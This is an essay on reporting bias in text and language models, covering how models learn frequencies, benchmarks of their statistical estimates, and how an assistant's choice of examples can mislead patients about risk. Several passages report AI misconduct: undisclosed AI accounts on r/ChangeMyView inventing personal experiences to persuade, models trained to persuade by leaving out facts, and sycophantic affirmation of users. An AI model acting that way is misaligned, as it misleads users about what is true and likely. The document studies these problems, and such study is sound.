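In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared nearly four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". They also compared mentions of crashes with American transport figures for 2006. The last column shows the number of mentions per crash.

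| | Crashes | Miles traveled per crash | Mentions in the text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 388,000 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 122,000 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 79.7 million | 603,933 | 7,276 |

Per mile, motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often as planes, but the text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. The last column is only a rough guide because the mentions could refer to crashes in any year or country, but that could hardly explain a difference of several thousandfold.

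Gordon and Van Durme give two main reasons for such gaps. People leave out what their listeners already know, so they mention a man with one leg but not "the man with two legs". They also prefer to talk about what interests them, however rare it is.

A computer that treats the written record as representative can reach absurd conclusions. Cyc, a project to build a database of common sense, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because the only people from that time in its database were famous. This error is selection neglect, and it occurred without any influence from vividness or emotion.

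### From mentions to predictions

Suppose event A is 99 times as common as event B. People write about one in 1,000 cases of A and one in two cases of B. The share of the text that is about B is

(frequency of B × chance of a report of B) / (the same product for A + the same product for B).

Out of 100,000 events, 99,000 are As and 1,000 are Bs. People write about 99 of the As and 500 of the Bs, so Bs make up 500 of the 599 mentions, or about 83%, but only 1% of the events.

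A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text. It assigns a probability to each possible word, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If a passage is about to name one of the two events, and the model gives B a probability of *q*, the average penalty is

−0.83 ln(q) − 0.17 ln(1 − q).

The average penalty is lowest, at about 0.46, when *q* is 83%. If *q* were the true rate of 1%, the penalty would be about 3.8. Training therefore pushes the model toward the frequency of mentions, even if the true rate appears elsewhere in the text.

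But training on the same text can also teach the model the true rate. After the words "the share of cases that are B is", the best prediction is the figure writers usually give, which may well be 1%.

A model could also work out the rate from the mentions if it had learned how selective writers are. The text has about 5.05 Bs for every A, and people are 500 times as likely to report a B as an A. Dividing 5.05 by 500 gives the true odds of a B, about 1 to 99. The correction has to be fairly accurate, though. If the model treated Bs as only 50 times as likely to be reported, it would put their share at about 9% instead of 1%.

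Text also contains indirect evidence about ordinary things. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that they normally sleep daily. So a model could learn what is common from sentences written for some other purpose. How well models do this has to be measured, and the results changed as models grew larger.

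### Green bananas and larger models

In 2020, Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi applied Gordon and Van Durme's tests to early language models. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) reports that Shwartz and Choi found the models overestimated rare events and actions, and so amplified the bias in their training text.

Colors then became a popular test, because researchers can ask people what color things usually are. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) note in *The World of an Octopus* that "green banana" is more than four times as common in Google's collection of books as "yellow banana". They had people rate how often 521 objects appear in each of 11 colors. Writers gave a color in about 6% of mentions of objects with one typical color, such as carrots, but in 20% of mentions of objects that could be any color, such as shirts. This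 is what we'd expect if writers leave out the obvious.

The models Paik and colleagues tested reflected how text describes the colors of objects. For objects with one typical color, counting phrases in books identified the color 44% of the time, and the best model did so 43% of the time. Models trained on images as well as text did better overall.

Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, extended the tests to shape, material and size. They found that larger models did no better, and concluded that the data was the key factor. A single unusual case can dominate a count. In one of their examples, the color that appears most often with "penguin" in Wikipedia is blue, because Wikipedia has an article about a species called the blue penguin.

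Liu and colleagues tested much larger models and found the opposite, that accuracy improved with size. After five solved examples, the largest version of GPT-3 named the right color for 82% of the single-color objects, compared with 20% for the smallest version. Google's PaLM reached 81%. As PaLM grew, its answers moved closer to people's judgments and slightly further from the counts in books, so it wasn't simply memorizing which words appear together.

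Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models may draw on longer passages, or may have learned what a word like "most" implies. The solved examples also helped. Without them, GPT-3 scored 71% and PaLM 53%, so the models apparently contained some knowledge that didn't show up in answers to a plain question.

I would be wrong to infer too much about risks from this.

Naming a banana's usual color only requires ranking yellow above green, but judging a risk requires knowing how much more common one outcome is than another.

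Events seem to be harder for language models than colors. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) compared the probabilities that models assigned to pairs of sentences. The models almost always assigned a higher probability to "The teacher bought the laptop" than to "The laptop bought the teacher". They were less consistent when the alternative was merely unlikely, as with "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". Reporting bias is a plausible reason, since hardly anyone writes about laptops buying teachers, but a boy tutoring his nanny is unusual enough to be worth writing about.

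### Estimates of real rates

More recently, researchers have asked models for actual statistics. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers with ten sets of American data on subjects such as health, drug use, work and crime. A score of 0 meant a model did no better than a simple guess, such as treating every answer as equally likely, and 100 meant its answers were statistically indistinguishable from the data.

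When asked for a probability, the best models averaged 41 on the simpler questions, which gave at most one characteristic such as age, and 33 on questions that combined several. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the freely downloadable models on a selection of these harder questions, but they still did not do well. Giving everyone the overall average would have scored 46, and Plečko and colleagues note that using this as the baseline would have brought every model's score close to zero.

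In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked language models for 178 statistics, such as the average weight of American adults with a particular combination of conditions, and compared the answers with estimates from small random samples. The models' estimates were about as accurate as those from a sample of five. On health statistics, o4-mini came closer to the truth than a sample of five 74% of the time, but it beat a sample of 30 only 38% of the time. On salaries, the figures were 37% and 9%.

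An estimate worth five cases is useful when there is nothing else, but even a modest amount of data should outweigh it. If a model guessed that the drug in the hospital example harms 10% of patients, and we counted that guess as five patients, combining it with the 1,000 records would give (0.5 + 20) / 1,005, or 2.04%, barely more than the 2% from the records alone. Models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, so a user can't easily tell which guesses to trust.

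These results probably understate what the best models can do at the end of 2026, since both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier. Both also used many questions about combinations of characteristics that few people have written about. A model may give the correct national homicide rate and still get the average cholesterol of a narrow group of patients wrong.

Neither study tested models on causes of death or measured whether they overestimate the dramatic ones. The low scores therefore show that models lacked statistical knowledge, but not that reporting bias caused the gap. Asking current models about the 41 causes of death that Lichtenstein and colleagues used would be an easy and much more direct test.

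For some risks, there is no true rate to compare estimates with. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates from 241 models, which averaged 10.2%, with nine in ten models between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human experts don't agree this closely. Newer models agreed with one another more than older ones did, but this doesn't make 10% more likely to be right. Like neighbors in an availability cascade, models that learned from much the same text don't form their estimates independently.

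### What search and reasoning change

Looking up a rate should work better than guessing it, but there is little evidence so far. Plečko and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 web access for 11 tasks on which it had scored zero, and it scored zero on all of them again. Search would presumably help more with a widely published figure than with these tasks, since a web page may not list the exact combination of characteristics they involve.

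In tests by Renda and colleagues, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, weren't clearly more accurate, though they tended to judge their own uncertainty better. This makes sense if the problem is missing information, because thinking longer can't supply a number the model never learned, though it can help the model combine numbers it already has.

### Knowing the rate and giving the unusual example anyway

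A model can fail because it hasn't learned that B makes up 1% of events. It can also have learned this and give the correct figure when asked, but still write about B whenever someone wants an example. The training penalty allows the second failure because the best prediction in a statistical report differs from the best prediction in a story.

Asking a model for several examples would reveal the second failure. If ten examples were drawn at the true rate, there would be only about a 10% chance that any were Bs. If they were drawn by frequency of mention, about eight would be Bs. A researcher could then ask the same model for the rate. A correct answer would show that the examples weren't due to ignorance of the rate.

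Plečko and colleagues asked language models for the probability that a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana, and also whether a person of that age has used it. On the simpler questions, the best models scored an average of 41 when asked for a probability but only 22 when asked for a yes or no, so the form of a question affects how much statistical knowledge shows up in the answer.

However, this gap isn't good evidence that models favor newsworthy cases. If a quarter of 16-year-olds had used marijuana, "no" would be the sensible answer about any one of them, but a model that always answered "no" would score badly because its answers would imply a rate of 0%. That error overstates the common case. There is little direct evidence on how often current models give unrepresentative examples even when they can state the correct rate.

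If a model doesn't know the rate, better statistics in its training text or a good search tool could fix that. They wouldn't necessarily change which examples it picks, though, and searching for examples may make the choice worse by returning news stories, which favour unusual cases.

### A new case against a known rate

Besides learning from skewed text, a model might overreact to an anecdote in the user's question. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes a test of the availability heuristic. The model estimates how likely an outcome is with and without a recent example of that outcome, and the difference between its answers measures the bias.

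Some difference may be justified, since even one random case is evidence when little else is known. To separate bias from learning, the test would have to give the model a rate based on many cases or make clear that the example is irrelevant.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites research on availability in describing one of its four families of bias. But the data for that family test whether a model's choice between two options depends on which comes first. It did in 30% to 66% of cases, depending on the model. That is a serious flaw, but it has nothing to do with how easily examples come to mind.

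Huang and colleagues found that adding warnings against bias to prompts lowered accuracy by about 4 points on a set of judgment tasks that included the use of base rates. They tested only three models, all from older generations, so newer ones may respond better.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) comes closest to testing a statistic against new cases. It measures how much weight models give to earlier evidence when they see 16 new observations. For one model, Qwen3.5-122B, a record of 16 earlier observations counted as only about four, and a record of 64 counted as 23 to 28, depending on the question. The new cases therefore had too much influence. When the prompt gave only a rate, it counted as 73 observations for one question and 17 for another. It's hard to say which weight is right without knowing how many cases the rate was based on, but the weight shouldn't depend so much on the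 question.

Written-out reasoning seems to help here. In 94% to 99% of its reasoning traces, each model added the old and new counts and calculated a single proportion, which is the right approach if all the observations are equally informative.

These observations were not presented as stories. Researchers could easily adapt the B-12 experiment by Line and colleagues to test a story's effect by giving a model the 87.3% success rate, with or without Jamie's account, and asking how effective the injections are. Jamie is already among the failures in the statistic, so any change in the estimate would be a mistake.

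### Named victims and model donations

*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) tested whether models favor identifiable victims by asking 16 of them to allocate up to $5 of hypothetical money. They gave an average of $4.06 to a child with a name and a story and $3.79 to victims described by statistics, an effect size of d = 0.22. That is larger than the effect in people, which was close to zero in recent replications.

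The average combines opposite tendencies. Kimi K2.5 strongly favored the named child (d = 1.56), while GPT-5.2 favored the statistical victims (−0.85). Two models gave the full $5 every time. Raiyan suspects that training on human feedback strengthens the effect, partly because the effect was much larger in the version of Llama 3 70B trained to follow instructions (1.38) than in the original (0.47). But the two versions may differ in other ways, as Raiyan acknowledges, and GPT-5.2's result shows that such training doesn't always produce a preference for the named child.

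Another experiment varied how the models reasoned before giving:

| Instruction | Gift to the named child | Gift to statistical victims | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Think step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Think about the victims' feelings | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Think about cost-effectiveness | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

Step-by-step reasoning strengthened the preference, and only reasoning about cost-effectiveness removed it. Raiyan proposes that each sympathetic sentence a model writes makes another more likely, but hasn't yet checked the models' reasoning for this pattern.

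Knowing about the effect didn't help either. Models could nearly always define it when asked, but when it was explained to them before they gave, they gave the same amount to the named child and 18 cents less to statistical victims. Raiyan likens this to the original experiments with Rokia, but in those experiments the explanation mainly reduced gifts to the child.

Some of these prompts use Rokia's story, and the models' training data probably included descriptions of the original experiments. Some models may have been reproducing a published result, especially when the prompt told them to act as a participant in a behavioral economics study. The two appeals also differed in more than the name, as they did in the original experiments, and the results concern donations, not estimates of how common hunger is.

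*BAIT* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to find news passages likely to bias readers, includes the identifiable victim effect. Its definition excludes personal stories accompanied by statistical context, which overestimates how much statistics offset a story's influence. In the vaccine experiments, forum posts changed how risky a vaccine felt even to readers who knew the side-effect rate. A model that applies the benchmark's definition correctly could therefore fail to flag a misleading story that is accompanied by statistics.

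## When an example chosen by an AI system misleads

A language model may have accurate information about how common something is and still illustrate it with an unusual case. Whether this misleads readers depends on how they interpret the case and how much of the answer they remember.

### Three true answers to one question

Suppose a patient who is about to have a hernia repaired asks an AI assistant, "Is this operation safe?" In this invented example, hospitals have records of 10,000 similar operations. Twenty patients had a serious complication, and two of those suffered a permanent injury. The assistant could truthfully give any of these answers:

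| Content | Answer |
|---|---|
| Rate alone | About 2 in 1,000 patients have a serious complication. |
| Rate and typical case | About 2 in 1,000 patients have a serious complication. One patient, a 44-year-old electrician, went home the same afternoon, was sore for a week and returned to work after two. |
| Rate and disaster | About 2 in 1,000 patients have a serious complication. One patient, a 41-year-old teacher, went home the same afternoon. The surgeon had cut her bowel without noticing. Three days later she was in intensive care with blood poisoning, and she has never been able to return to work. |

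Right after reading, most people would probably put the risk close to 2 in 1,000 whichever answer they got. Judging by the vaccine experiments, the teacher's story would mainly affect how dangerous the operation feels. The electrician's story might make little difference, like that of the successful patient in the B-12 experiments. But those experiments involved much more common outcomes, and people may be worse at handling a rate as small as 0.2%.

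The effects of the two answers would probably differ more by the next day. If people remembered the answers as well as participants in the product-review experiment remembered stories and statistics, 45 of every 100 people who read about the teacher would remember her but not the rate. Suppose those 45 guess that the risk is 2% and the other 55 still say 0.2%. The average estimate is then about 1%, five times the true figure. This may be too pessimistic, because some people would forget the number but remember that complications were rare.

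People who remembered only the electrician would expect a smooth recovery, and nearly all of them would be right. People who read only the rate and then forgot it would return to their earlier beliefs about surgery. So the rate alone isn't obviously the best answer, even though it's the plainest.

### Why an unmarked example seems typical

In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice pointed out that people convey more than their words mean, because listeners assume that a speaker is trying to be helpful and relevant. If a driver has run out of gas and a passerby mentions a garage around the corner, the driver will assume the garage is open, because it would be pointless to mention a closed one. Grice called such an unstated message an implicature.

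The patient can reason about the teacher in the same way. They asked what was likely to happen to them, and the assistant told them about her. If her case had almost no bearing on their prospects, a helpful speaker would have left it out or pointed out how unusual it was. The patient can therefore conclude that cases like hers must be fairly common.

A speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a few words, but the rate given in the same answer cancels this one only in part. A careful reader will realize that the teacher is one of the 2 in 1,000, but may then assume that the others ended up like her. Only two of the 20 serious complications caused a permanent injury, so a reader who assumes this would overestimate the risk of permanent injury tenfold, even while remembering every word of the answer.

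A patient might also think the assistant chose the teacher because she resembles them. If the patient is a 43-year-old teacher and has said so, they could reasonably conclude that the 0.2% rate is too low for people like them. This inference becomes more reasonable as the assistant learns more about its users, so an example chosen for some other reason can mislead them more.

People are probably less likely to draw these inferences from a newspaper, because they know that newspapers report unusual events. Someone who asks an AI system a direct question has more reason to expect a representative case.

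Implicature can't fully explain why examples influence people, though. Forum posts still affected perceived vaccine risk when reading them was optional, and viewers generalized from a prison guard even after hearing that he was atypical. Cancelling the implicature may therefore not remove all of the effect.

### Fair uses of an unusual case

An unusual case can be the best example if the reader knows why it was chosen. The teacher's case could show how a small cut in the bowel leads to blood poisoning days later, which would help patients recognize the warning signs. It could also refute a claim that only frail patients suffer permanent injuries, or show how bad a serious complication can be.

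The assistant could mark the case as unusual by writing: "About 1 operation in 5,000 leaves the patient with a permanent injury. This is how it happened to one patient." A number is safer than a word such as "rarely", which one reader may take to mean 1 in 50 and another 1 in 50,000. The rate also has to describe cases like the one in the story. The assistant's original figure of 2 in 1,000 was correct, but it covered a much broader group of mostly milder cases.

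### Intent, typicality, effect and objection

The patient is just as wrong whether the assistant meant to mislead or mentioned the teacher only because medical disasters are overrepresented in the text it learned from. Judging an example by whether the speaker meant to create a false belief fits the ordinary idea of deceit and spares people who tell a striking story in good faith, but it overlooks misleading examples given without that intent.

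Intent is also hard to identify in a system trained by rewarding results. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained language models to move another model toward a chosen position on a disputed claim, and based the reward on the position the other model ended up taking, regardless of the truth. A model could learn from such training to leave out inconvenient facts without anyone intending to teach it that.

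Requiring examples to be typical avoids questions about motive. It would rule out the teacher, but it would do so even when a patient asks for the worst that can happen. Some treatments also have no typical patient. If a drug cures half of the people who take it and does nothing for the rest, the average result is half a cure, which no patient experiences.

Another test compares the reader's beliefs with the truth. Call the true risk p, the reader's estimate after the rate alone e₀, and their estimate after the rate and the example e₁. The example makes the reader less accurate if

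|e₁ − p| > |e₀ − p|.

This test is close to the definition of misleading emphasis, and researchers can measure everything in it. They would have to measure each reader's error, though, because an average can hide mistakes. If the example moves half of the readers from 0.2% to 0% and the other half to 0.4%, the average is still correct but every reader is now wrong. The result can also change quickly. A frightening story passes the test if it happens to correct one reader's excessive optimism, even though it would mislead the next reader.

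The test has a more serious problem if developers use it to decide what an assistant should leave out. The assistant could withhold a true and important case because people tend to overreact to it.

A fourth option is to ask whether the patient would object if they learned how the assistant picked the example. Most would object if it had searched 10,000 records for the worst outcome, but few would mind if it had looked for an ordinary recovery. This test doesn't depend on the assistant's intent, and it allows warnings that the patient asked for.

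But people don't always object when they should. A nervous patient may be glad that the assistant mentioned only good outcomes. Others may not see the problem, since many of Enke's participants ignored missing numbers even though they knew exactly why they were missing. A language model may also be unable to report how it picked an example, and any reason it gives could be made up afterward.

A better test is whether the patient would change their *estimate* after seeing the rate and learning how unusual the example was and what it left out. Someone who was falsely reassured would have to change it, even if they had enjoyed the reassurance. Someone who read about a disaster in a story that already included that information wouldn't. The story might still frighten them, but it wouldn't have misled them about how often such disasters happen.

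### When leaving out the disaster misleads

Suppose two operations both have a serious complication rate of 2 in 1,000. After one, a serious complication means two extra nights in the hospital. After the other, it usually means a permanent disability. A patient who learns only the rates can't tell which operation risks disability, and a story about an electrician who recovered quickly won't help. A vivid case of the complication would give the patient information they need.

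A British court case shows what can go wrong when a professional withholds a frightening possibility. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, had a 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't tell her, believing that a grave outcome was very unlikely and that women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. In 2015, the UK Supreme Court ruled that the doctor should have warned Montgomery, and that percentages alone can't settle whether a risk matters to a patient.

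The obstetrician may have been right about how patients would react. But a woman who chooses a caesarean because of a small risk of a terrible outcome may have judged the risk correctly and care more about avoiding that outcome than her doctor does.

A vivid description of an outcome can make people less sensitive to its probability, as in the arsenic experiment. The fairest answer about the hernia operation would probably include both patients, say how common each one's outcome is, and give the teacher no more words than the electrician.

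### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both address true statements that mislead in their published descriptions of how they want their models to behave. Anthropic says Claude must avoid selective emphasis and "misleading implicature", so describing a disaster without saying that it is unusual can break the rule even if every sentence is true. The rule covers only attempts to mislead, so it wouldn't clearly apply if the model mentioned an injured teacher out of habit. But Anthropic also asks Claude to volunteer information that a user would want, which in this case would include how rare the teacher's injury is. Claude may choose what to emphasize out of compassion, as long as this doesn't mislead anyone.

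OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values in October 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes one of them, honesty and transparency, as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another, minimizing harm, includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. This comes closer to a test of effects, because a false belief can be foreseeable even if nobody intends it.

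In an earlier version of its Model Spec, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, OpenAI told models not to lie "either by making untrue statements or by omitting important context". According to McKay's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, that version also told them not to steer users through selective emphasis or omission. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October version with its predecessor in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the two similar in philosophy and practice.

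The October version also has a passage that resembles the objection test. OpenAI wants its models to consider "how the user might respond to relevant information" as well as what the user seems to want at the moment. But it warns them not to treat a prediction of what someone might eventually decide as a decision already made. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that the model should warn people about a mistake but let them make it. For the patient, this would mean telling them about the grave risk and how often it occurs, then letting them decide about surgery.

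These documents describe what the companies want. Whether their models choose fair examples is a separate question, and the evidence on it is thin.

### How AI systems have used cases to persuade

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from an experiment that caused an outcry. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions. They didn't tell users that the accounts were automated. For each post, language models wrote 16 replies, and a judge model chose one to publish. The researchers had told the models not to prioritize ethical considerations.

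In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analyzed 1,532 of these comments and found that 671 (43.8%) used a vivid, emotional or recent case as evidence of how common or likely something was. Only 313 (20.4%) explicitly generalized from a few cases to a whole population. So at least 358 comments, more than half of those that relied on a vivid case, left readers to make the generalization themselves, as the patient does after reading about the teacher.

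Jaidka and Ahmed labeled only 1.4% of the comments as neglecting a base rate, but they applied that label only when the context included information about the base rate. A comment that told a striking story and never mentioned a rate couldn't qualify, so the low figure is weak evidence that such neglect is rare.

Many of the cases were also false. Nearly 65% of the comments claimed authority from personal experience, which a language model doesn't have. In one comment against limiting democracy to the educated, the model wrote "I've met construction workers" who explain social issues better than most political analysts. The comments therefore show that models will use individual cases to support claims about frequency, but they provide little evidence of how models choose among true cases.

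The analysis also can't establish that AI systems do this more than people. The researchers compared the AI-written comments with earlier findings on human comments for appeals to authority and expressions of disagreement, but not for vivid cases. A language model assigned the labels, and two human raters agreed with 96% and 92% of the availability labels they checked, though the researchers had used the same sample to improve the model's instructions. The researchers didn't measure what readers believed, and the models that wrote the comments date from 2024.

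AI may persuade people more effectively with facts and evidence than with stories. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments with nearly 77,000 participants, in which 19 language models argued about political issues. The researchers tried several strategies, including storytelling, and found that telling models to provide facts and evidence worked best. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

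If this holds more widely, developers who reward persuasion may get fewer stories and more one-sided lists of facts. But stories and facts overlap, because a true report about one patient is also a fact that someone can check. And the experiments measured political opinions, not estimates of how common something is.

Models can also mislead about frequency when they summarize, by dropping the limits of a finding. In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the scientific texts they summarized. Most of the models tended to generalize more broadly than the originals, such as by turning a result about the patients in one trial into a claim about patients in general. The odds of such a generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by people. A model that did this with the teacher's medical record could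 present one surgeon's mistake as a general danger of the operation. Newer models may be more careful, and the study didn't test whether readers noticed the difference.

### A chatbot that offers only agreeable truths

An assistant can also mislead by choosing truths that a user will like. Suppose ten true facts suggest that an operation is worthwhile and ten equally strong ones suggest that it isn't. Each fact, if someone came across it by chance, would double the odds in its direction. One patient starts out 60% sure that the operation is worthwhile, and another 40% sure. The assistant gives each patient five facts that support the way they already lean.

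If the patients treat these facts as a random selection, the first patient's odds rise from 1.5 to 1 to 1.5 × 2⁵ = 48 to 1, a probability of 98%. The second patient's odds fall to 1 to 48, or 2%. They started 20 percentage points apart and are now nearly certain of opposite conclusions, although everything the assistant told them was true and the full set of facts is evenly balanced.

A patient who knew that the assistant always agreed with them would learn nothing from its choice of facts, and should stay at 60%. In practice, people don't know how strong this tendency is. In 2026, Kartik Chandra and colleagues simulated conversations between a chatbot and a perfectly rational user. They found that the user could become very confident of something false, even if the chatbot said only true things, and even if the user knew that it might be biased toward agreeing with them.

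The simulation shows that such a spiral is possible but does not measure how often it happens to real people. Some evidence supports the behavior it assumes. In research by Myra Cheng and colleagues, cited by Jaidka and Ahmed, leading models affirmed users' actions substantially more often than people did, and that affirmation made users more convinced that they were right.

The experiments by Cheng and You provide some evidence that models can learn to tailor what they reveal. Larger and more capable models shifted the receiver's position more, and training substantially improved even a small model. But the receivers were language models, though 45 people who reviewed 149 transcripts to check their realism generally found that the receiver had changed its position in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. The reward also didn't penalize false statements, so the gains may not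 have come from selecting true ones.

### One assistant and a million patients

A thousand surgeons would tell their patients different stories, and some of their exaggerations would cancel out, whereas a single AI assistant repeats the same habits in every hospital. If a million patients ask it about the hernia operation and it mentions the teacher to 30% of them, 300,000 people will read about her, though only about 200 of the million will suffer an injury like hers. Two friends who compare their answers may also mistake her case for confirmation from two sources, as people do in an availability cascade.

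Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* discusses Anthropic's view that honesty matters for Claude partly because of Claude's position and influence in society. The same reasoning applies to the examples an AI system chooses. A slight preference for dramatic cases would do little harm in one surgeon, but in an AI assistant it could change thousands of decisions.

Drawing the example at random from all 10,000 patients can still mislead some readers. Across a million answers, the examples would match the true rates, but about 200 patients would read about a permanent injury and see no other example. If the assistant didn't say the injury was rare, those patients would be as badly misled as before.

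One advantage of scale is that an assistant is much easier to check than a surgeon. A researcher could ask it the same question 1,000 times. If its examples were drawn at random, about two would involve serious complications. If 300 did, that would show a strong bias toward such cases, which the developer could correct for every user at once.

The teacher's story misleads because of how her case compares with those of the patients the assistant didn't mention, so checking individual sentences won't find the problem. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) sorts biased language into 38 types that a reader or a program can look for in a sentence. Such a list can help identify loaded wording, but every sentence about the teacher could be accurate and neutral.

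### What nobody has measured

There seem to be no published figures on how often current assistants illustrate a risk with an example, how unusual those examples are, or how often the assistants say so. It's also unclear whether people consider an assistant's example more typical than one in a newspaper, or what they believe about the risk a day later.

An experiment could settle much of this by comparing the three answers about the hernia operation with a fourth, in which the assistant tells the teacher's story but gives the rate of 1 in 5,000. Participants would estimate how many of 10,000 patients have a serious complication and how many suffer a permanent injury, because the teacher's story could distort either estimate. They would also rate how dangerous the operation feels and decide whether to have it.

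To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between any two answers, the researchers would need about 1,570 people per answer, or 6,300 in all. A study of that size is feasible. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested an AI model on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, and health was one of the three subjects. The researchers should recruit more than the minimum because some participants will drop out, and they should question everyone again after a day and after a month because the largest differences may appear only once people have forgotten the rate.
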